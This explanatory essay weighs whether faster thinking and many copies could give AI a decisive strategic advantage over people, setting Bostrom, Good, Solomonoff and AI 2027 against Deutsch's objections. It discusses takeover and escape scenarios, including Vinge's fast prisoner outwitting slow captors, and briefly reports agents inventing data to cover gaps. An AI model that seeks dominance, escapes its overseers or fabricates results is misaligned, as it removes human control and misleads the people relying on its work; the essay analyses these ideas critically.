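# Whether faster thinking would let AI outcompete people, and whether human augmentation could keep pace

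## What thinking faster means, and how fast people and machines think now

An AI that thought fifty times as fast as a person would do about a year of thinking in a calendar week. That year is *subjective time*, which measures the thinking done in a period by how long a person would need to do it. The fiftyfold speed comes from AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. By September 2027 in the story, an American company runs 300,000 copies of its best model at about fifty times human thinking speed, and its human staff can barely follow what the copies are doing.

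Arithmetic of this kind supports a well-known argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do all the kinds of cognitive work people can. If such a system thinks much faster than people, or runs as many copies, its lead might grow until nobody could catch up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary for this argument, calls a lead large enough to dominate all rivals a *decisive strategic advantage*. The physicist David Deutsch has made the fullest reply. He holds that creativity and experiment do not speed up simply because the hardware does, and that people could use the same hardware to speed up their own thought.

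Both sides talk about speed, and the word covers several things that come apart in practice.

### Speed, copies and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on forms of superintelligence, summarizes the three he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves as more of them join or as they become better organized. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot, and it need not be fast. Bostrom thinks any one of the three could eventually produce the other two, though until then they differ in what they are good at.

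The difference between serial speed and copies matters most here. *Serial speed* is how fast one system gets through a chain of thoughts in which each step depends on the last. *Copies* are several instances of the same AI running at once, each on its own share of hardware. The reading-group guide gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. Groups also lose time communicating. The guide concludes that a fast single mind can do at least as well as a comparable group, since it could try the group's various approaches one after another. A group can't match the fast mind when the work can't be divided among its members.

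An operator with a fixed stock of chips can use them for faster sequential computation (depth) or for more computation side by side (breadth). In *From AGI to ASI*, Google DeepMind's Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list both as advantages that digital systems have over brains. They add that an operator can copy a program together with its memory, so a new instance starts with everything the original has learned. In the AI 2027 scenario, the company has 200,000 copies running at thirty times human speed in March 2027, and 300,000 at fifty times in September. Multiplying the September figures gives the equivalent of 15 million people thinking at human speed. But no single line of thought in that company moves faster than fifty times human speed, so a proof in which every lemma depends on the one before would gain the fiftyfold speedup but very little from the extra copies.

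In the same scenario, the September model also has an advantage in quality, since one copy slowed to human speed would still be a better AI researcher than any person alive. The fictional company therefore has all three advantages, and its success is weak evidence of what speed alone would do. Genewein and colleagues also combine speed and quality. They require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and to finish in perhaps a tenth of the time.

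### Why neurons and chips are a poor comparison

A common shortcut for comparing the thinking speeds of people and machines is to compare neurons with processors. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs through about two billion cycles, a ratio of ten million. *Superintelligence 5* cites the same figure from Bostrom for the speed of electronic parts relative to neurons. If this ratio measured thinking speed, a machine would do a year of human thinking in about three seconds.

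The rate at which a neuron fires or a chip cycles doesn't measure how fast a brain or a machine thinks. A brain has some 86 billion neurons working at the same time, so a great deal happens between one firing of a given cell and the next. A language model needs a vast number of operations to produce a single word. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model whose design is public, uses 49 billion of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for every token. A token is a word or a piece of one, on average about three quarters of an English word. Each of those parameters takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 100 billion operations per token. A processor that did one operation per cycle, at two billion cycles a second, would need about 49 seconds for each token. The model produces 78 tokens a second, so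 at that clock speed its hardware has to carry out nearly 4,000 operations per cycle for this one stream of text.

So the machine also gets its speed from parallel work, and clock rate is a poor measure of how fast either one thinks. A more sensible measure would be the number of steps per second that must happen in sequence. A language model produces tokens one at a time, and for each token the signal passes through the model's layers one after another. AI 2027 explains that a chain of reasoning with more steps than the model has layers must be written out as tokens and fed back in as input. A model with 100 layers that produces 78 tokens a second would take 7,800 sequential steps a second, about forty times the top firing rate of a neuron. That ratio is far smaller than ten million, and even it doesn't measure how much faster the model thinks, because nobody knows how many neuron firings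 are equivalent to one layer.

### Measured rates

Speaking and reading speeds are easier to measure than the speed of thought. People speak English at roughly 150 words a minute, or 2.5 a second, and adults read silently at around 240 a minute, or 4 a second. A chart in AI 2027 puts human thought at 10 words a second, while estimates of its information rate go as low as 10 bits a second.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis regularly publishes measurements of AI models' speed. It calculates output speed by dividing the tokens a model produces by the total time a request takes, including the initial wait. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives 45 to 49 tokens a second for the model OpenAI released in September 2026, depending on how much effort the user asks for. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 55 to 69 for the model Anthropic released that month. At three quarters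 of a word per token, the two models compare with people as follows.

| Human yardstick | GPT-6 Astra (34–37 words a second) | Claude Fable 5.1 (41–52 words a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, 2.5 words a second | 14–15 times as fast | 17–21 times as fast |
| Silent reading, 4 words a second | 8–9 times | 10–13 times |
| Thought at 10 words a second, as in AI 2027 | 3–4 times | 4–5 times |

The answer varies by a factor of four depending on the measure of human speed used. By the scenario's measure, fifty times human speed would be 500 words, or about 670 tokens, a second, which is ten to fifteen times the speed of these two models.

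Both already have successors, and Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for intelligence in late 2026. Serial speed also depends partly on price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price.

AI models take in text far faster than people do. Genewein and colleagues note that present models can ingest several books in seconds, whereas a person reading at 240 words a minute needs about six hours for one book of 90,000 words. The models' delay grows with the length of the input. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* reports that for two GPT-5.6 models, each further stretch of text added more delay than the last, while for two Claude models the added delay stayed close to constant.

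The time a model takes to finish an answer also depends on how much text it produces on the way. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared the two September models at full effort, and they tied on its Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests. Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 5.1 used 78,000. At 45 tokens a second for Astra and 69 for Fable, Astra would take about 10 minutes and Fable about 19, even though Fable produces tokens faster.

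The effort setting matters as much, so a single figure can't describe a model's speed. On a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis found that Astra took 3.1 minutes per task at its lowest setting, for a score of 43, and 19.2 minutes at its highest, for a score of 57. Raising the score from 55 to 57 doubled the time, from 9.4 minutes to 19.2. At the highest setting, users also wait an average of 200 seconds before the answer begins.

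### Timing people and machines on the same task

A fairer comparison is to time a person and an AI as they complete the same task. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* for tasks such as data analysis, writing and design. The agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps) took 88% less time than the human workers, so they were just over eight times as fast. But their work was worse, and they sometimes invented data to cover gaps, so their speed advantage for work of equal quality is presumably smaller.

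Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) found the opposite in *OSWorld-Human*, a study of agents that operate desktop programs. The agents took tens of minutes to do jobs that people usually finish in a few. Most of the delay came from the model's planning and checking, and even the best agents used 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as the job required. The two results are compatible because agents in the first study mostly wrote code, which suits them, while those in the second had to use screens and menus designed for people.

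Both studies used models that are now old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in simulations of OSWorld 2.0, a newer test of computer use, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 and scored lower. The company also claims that Astra can do many time-consuming everyday tasks faster than its users can. That may well be true, but a comparison between two models does not establish it.

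The widely quoted "time horizon" reported by the research organization METR measures the length of tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. A one-hour horizon at 50% reliability means that the AI succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, whether the AI itself runs for five minutes or three hours. AI 2027 cites METR's finding that the horizon for coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The horizon can double without any change in the AI's speed. Similarly, when the scenario's forecasters project that AI will succeed at tasks that would take a skilled person years, this doesn't imply that the AI would run for any particular length of time.

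### Amdahl's law

Suppose the speed-up is real and large. How much sooner does the whole job finish? Computer engineers have a rule for this, Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl: speeding up one part of a process cannot save more time than that part took. Let the whole job take one unit of time at the old pace. Call the share of it that gets faster *p*, and the factor by which that share gets faster *s*. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, and the faster share now takes *p*/*s*. The overall speed-up *S* is the old time divided by the new:

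S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work that gets faster (p) | S at s = 10 | S at s = 100 | S with no limit on s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If a one-year research project is half thinking and half waiting for experiments, thinking a hundred times as fast cuts the six months of thinking to less than two days but doesn't shorten the six months of waiting. Thinking a million times as fast saves less than two more days. The experiments are a *bottleneck*, a step that faster thinking does not shorten. Deliveries and official approvals can be bottlenecks too.

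AI 2027 allows for this. In its scenario for March 2027, the AI workforce writes code at thirty times human speed, but the company's algorithmic progress is only four times as fast. If Amdahl's law alone explained the difference, *p* would be about 0.78. That estimate is rough because AI 2027 also counts diminishing returns to extra coding labor, and because the workforce is larger as well as faster.

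The formula also takes *p*, the share of the work that speeds up, as given, but much of the dispute is over its value. It differs from field to field, since a mathematician waits for very little and a drug trial has to wait for patients to recover or not. Faster thinking may also change *p* itself. A team with a century of subjective time between two experiments could choose the second one far better and might not need a third, which would shorten the part of the job that the formula holds fixed. At a hundredfold speed-up, raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.99 increases a year's output from about nine years of ordinary progress to about fifty.

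## The case that speed and copies would be decisive

Amdahl's law limits what a fixed advantage in speed can achieve. The argument that speed would be decisive is about an advantage that grows, because the AI spends some of its time on making itself faster. It has five steps:

1. A machine can match human thought (an engineering claim).
2. The same thinking can then run faster than a person's, and in many copies (engineering).
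3. More thinking per day yields better technology and strategy (discovery).
4. Some of the gain goes into making the AI faster still (engineering and discovery together, since someone has to find an improvement before anyone can build it).
5. The lead therefore grows until rivals cannot respond (power).

Different writers supplied these steps between 1951 and 2025, and they were much surer of some than of others.

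### Matching human thought, then speeding it up

In 1951 Alan Turing thought it "probable" that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" once they had begun to think (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain was more likely than not within a hundred years (quoted in Open Philanthropy 2016). If it came, he thought it would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until some time between 1972 and 1989. By 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an "ultraintelligent" machine would exist by the end of the century. The novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

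Good's dates were wrong, though the hundred years he allowed don't end until 2059. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on the dates, because it starts whenever such a machine arrives. The argument's first step doesn't require consciousness either, since, as Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) point out, a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences.

The second step involves the largest numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), hold that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times as fast as people, if not millions or billions. An online supplement to the book, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, gives the calculation. A transistor can switch a billion times a second, while a neuron fires about a hundred times. Even if reproducing one firing took a thousand transistor operations,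 one after another, the hardware could reproduce a million firings in sequence every second, 10,000 times as many as the neuron.

This is a better argument than simply citing the ten-million-to-one ratio of chip speed to neuron speed, because it allows for the work that goes into a single firing and counts only steps that must happen in order. It leaves out the computation that decides whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares say that scientists have no agreed figure for this, but that they themselves would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand sequential steps. Their number is also a claim about what transistors allow, not a forecast about any product. A language model that passes through 7,800 layers a second runs at less than a hundredth of their figure of a million, even if one layer does as much as one firing.

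A more cautious version of the argument appears in a forum discussion, *Good depictions of speed mismatches between advanced AI*. If chips are ten million times as fast as the brain's parts, an AI could be 100,000 times worse than the brain at spreading its work over many parts and still think a hundred times as fast. The 100,000 is made up, but it illustrates how an AI could waste most of its hardware's speed advantage and still think faster than people. Irving John Good estimated that computers would pulse perhaps a million times as fast as the brain, but concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" anyway (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

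The claim about copies is better supported than the claim about speed, since operators copy software every day. The cost of running the copies limits how many they can use. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that better hardware and more efficient software cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. If that went on for ten years, a job that now takes a billion dollars' worth of computing would cost about a thousand dollars. They add that more advanced systems may need much more computing than today's, which would use up part of the saving.

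### People in slow motion

The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses slow-motion video to help people picture speeds like these. *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* explains why. People often ask him for a story of how AI could go wrong, then think of a way to prevent that particular scenario and go back to seeing no risk. So he now starts with high-speed camera footage of a crowd on a station platform, in which the people look almost like statues. He then asks his listener to imagine AI systems deciding and acting ten million times as fast as people for one year, which would be ten million years of subjective time. To such systems, he says, people would be "plant-like or rock-like" objects.

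The table gives the arithmetic for several speed-ups, using a person who walks at 1.4 metres a second.

| Speed-up | One second seems to last | The walker seems to cover |
|---|---|---|
| 26 (the video, by one commenter's estimate) | 26 seconds | 5 centimetres a second |
| 50 (AI 2027) | 50 seconds | 3 centimetres a second |
| 10,000 (Yudkowsky and Soares) | nearly 3 hours | half a metre an hour |
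| 10 million (Critch) | 116 days | 12 millimetres a day |

In the last row, the walker moves at about the pace of a growing plant, so Critch's comparison is apt if his number is right. Several commenters thought the number far too high, and one of them called a hundredfold speed-up plausible instead. The film slows people down by much less than that. The commenter who estimated a factor of 26 divided the camera's 1,300 frames a second by the video's 50. People already look nearly frozen at that rate, which is not far above the 14 to 21 times by which recent models outpace human speech.

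Critch tried the argument on about thirty people and showed about half of them the video. He thought those who watched it spent much longer coming up with dangers of their own. This is some evidence that the video persuades people, but not about whether the argument is right.

The problem is the assumption that the AI would also act ten million times as fast, since a camera only has to watch. One commenter pointed out that the energy needed to move something rises with the square of its speed, so a military drone flying a hundred times as fast would need ten thousand times the energy. Others replied that a fast AI could get a great deal done at ordinary physical speed. They said it could hold thousands of conversations at once, and check facts and weigh alternatives before every sentence without the listener noticing a pause. One of them suggested imagining a war in which one side gets only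 four days for every year the other side gets, a handicap of about ninety to one. That side would be at a severe disadvantage however well it kept its secrets.

### Advantages besides speed

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds would have over human ones, all of which grow as computing becomes cheaper and faster. The last column of the table shows which need only speed and which need something more.

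| Advantage | What it allows | Needed besides faster processing |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in and producing information at high bandwidth | Nothing for text; fast sensors and machinery for physical work |
| Internal processing speed | More steps in sequence, or more side by side | Nothing for sequential steps; divisible work and more hardware for the rest |
| Working memory | Keeping far more material in view and recalling it exactly | Memory capacity and bandwidth |
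| Independence from hardware | Moving to a better computer, possibly while running | A suitable computer to move to |
| Lossless copying | Backups, and new instances that keep everything the original learned | More hardware |
| Shared experience | Passing on what one instance learns to all the others | Fast connections, and similar instances if they are to pool raw learning signals |

Copying and shared experience are the strongest part of the argument because they address the main weakness of human groups, which is the time people lose explaining things to each other. People have to compress what they know into words, while similar copies of an AI could average the changes each makes to its parameters as it learns. However, Genewein and colleagues note that watching a recording of what another agent did is not always enough to learn how to make its decisions.

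They also report the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's worry that machines may never form the abstractions people do. People communicate so slowly that they have to form compact, abstract models of the world and of one another, but a machine without that limit may never need them. Training on human writing seems to supply at least some of these abstractions, though Genewein and colleagues leave open whether it supplies enough.

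Overall, they think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least counting collectives of AIs. They are just as confident that a superintelligence would not be omniscient or omnipotent.

### From more thought to faster machines

Good connected the third step to the fourth in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers sometimes drop this condition, though *Technological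 Singularity*, another version of Vinge's essay, keeps it.

The philosopher David Chalmers restates the argument in *The Singularity* as a chain of generations, each of which creates machines more intelligent than itself. The logic is sound, but it doesn't establish how quickly the generations would follow one another. If each took twice as long to design as the one before, the chain would never end, but it would be too slow to count as an explosion. Vinge argues that progress would be fast because people already solve problems far faster than natural selection does, by testing "what if" scenarios in their heads, and machines could run such tests even faster. This supports his conclusion only to the extent that the mental models used in the tests are accurate.

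Ray Solomonoff, who had worked on the mathematics of inference since the 1950s, was the first to work out a rate. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), he observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years through the work of at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers. He reasoned that if machines doubled the size of that community, the halving time would fall to two years. Cheaper computing would then allow more machine researchers, which would shorten the halving time again.

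His model has two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here *c* is the size of the research community, people and machines together, with the original human community counted as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is *x*, which also starts at 1. *R* is spending on machine researchers: at *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human community. *A* is about 0.173, the value at which people alone would double *x* every four years. Dividing the second equation by the first gives *x* in terms of *c*, and putting that back into the first leaves

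dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because *c* is squared, it grows by a larger percentage each year and reaches infinity in a finite time. That takes about four and a half years at *R* = 1, about 11 years at *R* = 0.1 and more than 21 years at *R* = 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

Solomonoff knew that an infinity usually means the equations have stopped being valid, and he admitted that his faith in undiscovered computing technologies rested only on past performance. Yet he thought it "very likely" that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years. In his equation with *R* = 0.1, the community reaches ten times its original size a little over a year before the infinity and a hundred times about six weeks before it. At that later point, the cost of computing would have to halve every two weeks. His hundredfold figure therefore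 depends on the part of the curve where, by his own warning, the equations may no longer be valid.

The model also assumes the third step. Its second equation makes percentage progress proportional to the number of researchers, regardless of how advanced computers already are or how long a new chip takes to build.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's version is more general, since it applies to any way of making a system smarter. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading-group guide to his chapter on the subject, gives it as a ratio:

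rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, whether by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance stays the same, twice the effort makes intelligence rise twice as fast.

Bostrom expects the effort spent on improving a machine to grow once it reaches human level, first because it would attract interest and investment. It might then reach the *crossover*, after which most of the effort comes from the machine itself, so that each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. He thinks recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the machine, is likely to fall meanwhile, because a project could buy much more hardware, find the one insight that a nearly complete system was missing, or let the machine read the whole internet. He concludes that going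 from human level to superintelligence would probably take either minutes to days or months to years, though he can't exclude decades or longer.

According to the guide, the chapter doesn't make this case. Developers would probably use the easy sources of improvement on the way to human level, so those sources wouldn't still be untapped when AI reached it. Language models since then support this objection, because companies trained them on much of the internet, with enormous amounts of hardware, while the models were still well short of human ability in many respects.

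The guide also argues that the crossover is probably not close, using Google as an example. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spent 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they would save 0.05% of their time. Google's product does help improve Google, but far too little for the improvements to build on one another. The effect would be much larger for an AI that did most of a laboratory's research, because it depends heavily on the share of the work the AI can do.

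Some evidence also suggests that more effort doesn't always bring faster progress. The guide compares funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980 after an oil crisis, with several measures of progress in those technologies. The two showed surprisingly little relationship, and some of the progress curves were almost straight. This is a single field, and money isn't the same as thought, but one would expect to see an effect here if effort were the main constraint.

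A critic, Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, shows how much depends on the bottom half of the ratio. Write *I* for intelligence, and let the effort be α*I* + β, where α*I* comes from the system and β from outside. With constant recalcitrance *k*,

dI/dt = (αI + β)/k

and intelligence grows exponentially. Now let recalcitrance rise with intelligence too, because the easy improvements go first. The top and bottom of the fraction grow together, the rate settles towards a constant, and intelligence climbs in a straight line. A similar change tames Solomonoff's model. If each percentage gain takes more researchers in proportion to the efficiency already reached, the infinity disappears, and at *R* = 0.1 the community ends up doubling about every five years.

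According to the guide, Bostrom expects diminishing returns from better diet, drugs, genetic enhancement and, eventually, brain emulation, so Benthall overstates when he says that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. But Bostrom's forecast depends on recalcitrance staying low for AI between crossover and superintelligence. He doesn't measure it in any of his arguments, and neither term of the ratio has a unit.

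Benthall also argues that recalcitrance must be high for at least one central ability, prediction. A system can't improve on perfectly accurate calculation or run faster than its hardware allows, it has no intelligent way to choose its starting assumptions, and better data has to come from the outside world. These limits are real, but we can't infer from them how close present systems are to reaching them. Benthall concedes that an AI company can buy hardware and collect data, so his case is strongest against a machine that improves only by rewriting its own code.

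Believers in the fourth step vary widely in how sure they are. Good wrote "unquestionably". Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, call his vision "quite plausible", and they quote the futurist Anders Sandberg, who was struck by how confident some participants at a workshop were about the speed of self-improvement. Yudkowsky described the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Genewein and colleagues say only that continued acceleration cannot be ruled out. In their account, AI adds to research while each advance takes more research than the last, and they think the difference between the two rates is hard to measure early on.

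### When a rival can no longer catch up

Whether the fifth step follows depends on how capability grows. Suppose two projects follow the same path, one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every four years, the leader stays about 9% ahead. If it doubles every two months, the leader stays eight times as capable. Faster doubling makes the lead larger, but under steady exponential growth the ratio between the projects doesn't increase over time. Under straight-line growth it shrinks.

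Only faster-than-exponential growth, such as Solomonoff's, makes the ratio between the leader and its rival grow. A year before the leader's curve reaches infinity, the leader would be about one and a half times as far along as its rival, and a month before, about seven times. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend any real curve of this kind into an S-shape long before it reaches infinity. A rival on the same path would then close much of the gap as the leader slowed.

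The claim about power therefore depends heavily on Bostrom's timescales. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in days, a rival project six months behind would still be below human level at the end, but if it took ten years, the same rival would stay close behind throughout. Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky at length on this point, doubts that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world.

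The calculation also assumes that each project makes its own discoveries. If the follower stole the leader's files, lossless copying would give it everything the leader's AI had learned. But the leader might use its advantage to stop the follower long before the ratio became large.

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, without relying on runaway growth, that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage. They cite the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated others with a modest lead, and add that AI's likely advantages look far from small. On this view, a large enough lead in speed would be decisive even without the fourth step.

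## The case that faster thinking does not by itself speed up knowledge

The argument that AI would gain a decisive lead assumes that more thinking per day brings more discovery. Critics deny this for two reasons, which people often confuse. The first is that creativity is a kind of program, so a system without it would not produce new explanations by running faster. The second is that even a creative mind has to wait for experimental results.

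The objection about creativity applies only to systems that cannot create explanations, so it would not apply to an AI that could. The objection about waiting applies to every mind, human or artificial, but even if it is right, speed still helps to a limited extent.

### Conjecture and criticism

Deutsch takes his account of creativity from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists guess explanations, which he called conjectures, rather than deriving theories from observations. They then look for errors in their guesses by argument or experiment, which eliminates some guesses and prompts better ones. Deutsch's 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* extends this account to all human learning. Someone who watches another person cut a groove in wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what each action is for before copying it, and most first guesses are wrong. Deutsch calls understanding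 reached this way *explanatory knowledge*. He reserves "thinking" for processes that create it, and would call a machine an AGI only if it could think in this sense.

He believes that Bayesian updating, the standard mathematics of learning from evidence, leaves out the step of guessing new hypotheses. A learner starts with a list of hypotheses and a probability for each, and evidence shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted it well. A hypothesis that isn't on the list never gains probability, however fast the learner works through the evidence. Updating can therefore choose among existing hypotheses or fine-tune them, but it can't produce a new one.

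In theory there is a way around this. Ray Solomonoff, whose growth model appeared above, also devised a rule of inference that puts every computable pattern on the list from the start and gives the simplest ones the most weight. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it "utterly intractable" in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. No real machine could run it. But it suggests that the difficulty is finding good guesses in a reasonable time, which makes creativity partly a matter of efficient search. Deutsch could fairly reply that a pattern can predict what comes next without explaining anything.

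The travelling-salesman problem shows that a better method can help much more than a faster machine. The task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and with 30 cities there are about 4 × 10³⁰ possible trips. The table compares two methods on a machine that does a billion steps a second and on another that is a million times as fast.

| Method | A billion steps a second | A million times as fast |
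|---|---|---|
| Check every round trip | 140 trillion years | 140 million years |
| Build up the shortest partial routes (a method from the 1960s) | 16 minutes | a thousandth of a second |

A millionfold speed-up doesn't rescue the bad method, but it does make the good one a million times faster. If creativity is a program, a faster computer should speed it up too. Deutsch relies on this when he says that people could use the same hardware to speed up their own thought. So he accepts that speed would help a mind that is already creative, and claims only that it can't supply creativity where it is missing.

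Deutsch's evidence is from prehistory, when, according to him, our ancestors had creative brains for hundreds of thousands of years but almost nothing changed within a lifetime. He thinks they used their creativity to copy their elders faithfully, in cultures that suppressed anything new. Running such a society fifty times as fast would only fit 100,000 years of near-standstill into 2,000. The standstill is a good example of thinking without progress, but its cause is uncertain. Small populations might also explain it, in which case more thinkers would have helped. Deutsch grants that population matters but says it has never been the biggest factor, citing how much ancient Athens achieved compared with the rest of the world at the time.

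### Fixed goals and open-ended thought

Developers usually train an AI by scoring what it does and adjusting it until it scores higher. Deutsch thinks this method can't produce an AGI, and he uses chess engines to explain why. An engine searches a tree of possible continuations for one that leads to checkmate. The tree is far too big to search completely, so he says every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has focused the search more narrowly on promising branches. A human player can decide mid-game to pursue the most interesting continuation, or invent a different game. The engine can't consider either option, and it plays well because its designers ruled such options out.

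Deutsch thinks a search for explanations has no fixed goal of this kind, because goals are ideas too and a thinker revises them along the way. He gave a further reason in TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview with a Dutch research organization, where he said that nobody can specify beforehand how an AGI should behave, because anyone who could would already have the answer.

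But people can often specify a test without knowing the answer. For example, they can write a proof checker before anyone has thought of the proofs it will confirm. In Walker's podcast *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch asks, as his favorite example, what someone in 1900 would have needed to know to produce as much electricity as people wanted in 2000. Nobody would have named the properties of the uranium atom, so a machine that couldn't think about uranium could never have invented nuclear power. Yet the goal, plentiful electricity, is fixed from the start. The example therefore shows that a discoverer must be free to consider any idea, not that it must be free to change its goal.

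Pinker accepted that a creative system would need no limits on its knowledge, but asked Deutsch why its goals couldn't stay fixed, like a thermostat's. Deutsch answered that an inventor in 1900 would have had to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy. A system making that choice would need values to guide it, and would eventually reach a dead end if it couldn't change them. This is plausible for intermediate goals, but it doesn't show that the final goal has to change when somebody can state it clearly. Deutsch's argument is stronger when nobody has yet posed the problem. Before smartphones existed, most people didn't expect one to be worth having, so it is hard to see what score someone training an AI would have used.

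Deutsch's account of human origins also complicates his argument. He holds that evolution favored our ancestors for preserving cultural knowledge, and that innovation brought them little or no benefit while their brains evolved. If so, open-ended thinking arose as a by-product of selection for something else. This isn't an exact counterexample, because natural selection has no written target and what counts as success keeps changing. But Deutsch leaves open the possibility of evolving an AGI in a virtual environment, though he objects that we don't know how to do it without causing vast suffering. Whether training towards a fixed score could have a similar by-product is partly an empirical question, and recent AI systems provide some test cases.

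### A dog's mind at high speed

Vernor Vinge made a similar point in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He uses this example to distinguish "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind that merely runs fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a profoundly different kind. Bostrom draws much the same distinction between speed superintelligence and quality superintelligence.

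In Patel's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, Deutsch says that a dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself until it gets free, because it has no concept of briefly making matters worse in order to get out. A faster dog would reach the end of its repertoire sooner. Patel objects that a cat can work out how to open a door by jumping on the handle, without having seen another cat do it, which looks like a conjecture followed by a test. Deutsch replies that the cat's genes contain a program sophisticated enough to deal with branches, and that the same program happens to work on door handles. He may be right, but this reply could explain almost anything clever an animal does, so it is hard to test. If animals do have a little creativity, a faster dog might create some new knowledge, though perhaps not much.

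The thought experiment shows that speeding up a mind doesn't turn it into a different kind of mind. It is persuasive because everyone already agrees that dogs lack something people have, but it gives no reason to think that a particular AI lacks it. If we replace the dog with a competent engineer, a thousand years of work would surely produce some new knowledge.

Vinge himself takes minds that are merely faster than ours very seriously. He asks readers to imagine being locked up by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year of planning for the prisoner would feel like about 32 seconds to the captors, and Vinge has little doubt that the prisoner would find a way to escape.

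He also expected such a mind to wear out within a few weeks of outside time. Later in *Technological Singularity*, he writes that a mind whose capacity never grows would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. At a millionfold speed-up, three thousand years would pass in about 26 hours. Both remarks are guesses, since nobody has lived that long. New experience might keep the mind from repeating itself, but most of it would come only as fast as events happen in the outside world.

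### Universal explainers

Deutsch argues from the theory of computation that machines could not exceed people in what they can understand, as people exceed dogs. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. He says that brains are universal in this sense and that thinking is a form of computation, so human brains can think anything an AGI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity". He calls people *universal explainers*, meaning that they could in principle understand anything that can be understood. He told Patel that even an ape's brain could probably run a human mind, if someone could make the intricate changes to its neurons.

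Minds also differ in knowledge. Deutsch says in Walker's dialogue that a universal machine has almost no built-in knowledge. It could speak any language, but only after someone created the program for it.

The mathematical result about universal machines is secure, but it assumes unlimited memory, which no brain has. The argument from universality also assumes that thinking is computation, though few people who expect AGI would dispute that. The harder problem is that a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. Someone working with pencil and paper at one operation a second would need over 3,000 years to complete the 100 billion operations that DeepSeek V4 Pro needs for a single token, and might finish with no idea what any of them were for. Universality implies that some program would give a human brain the understanding, but it doesn't show how to acquire that program.

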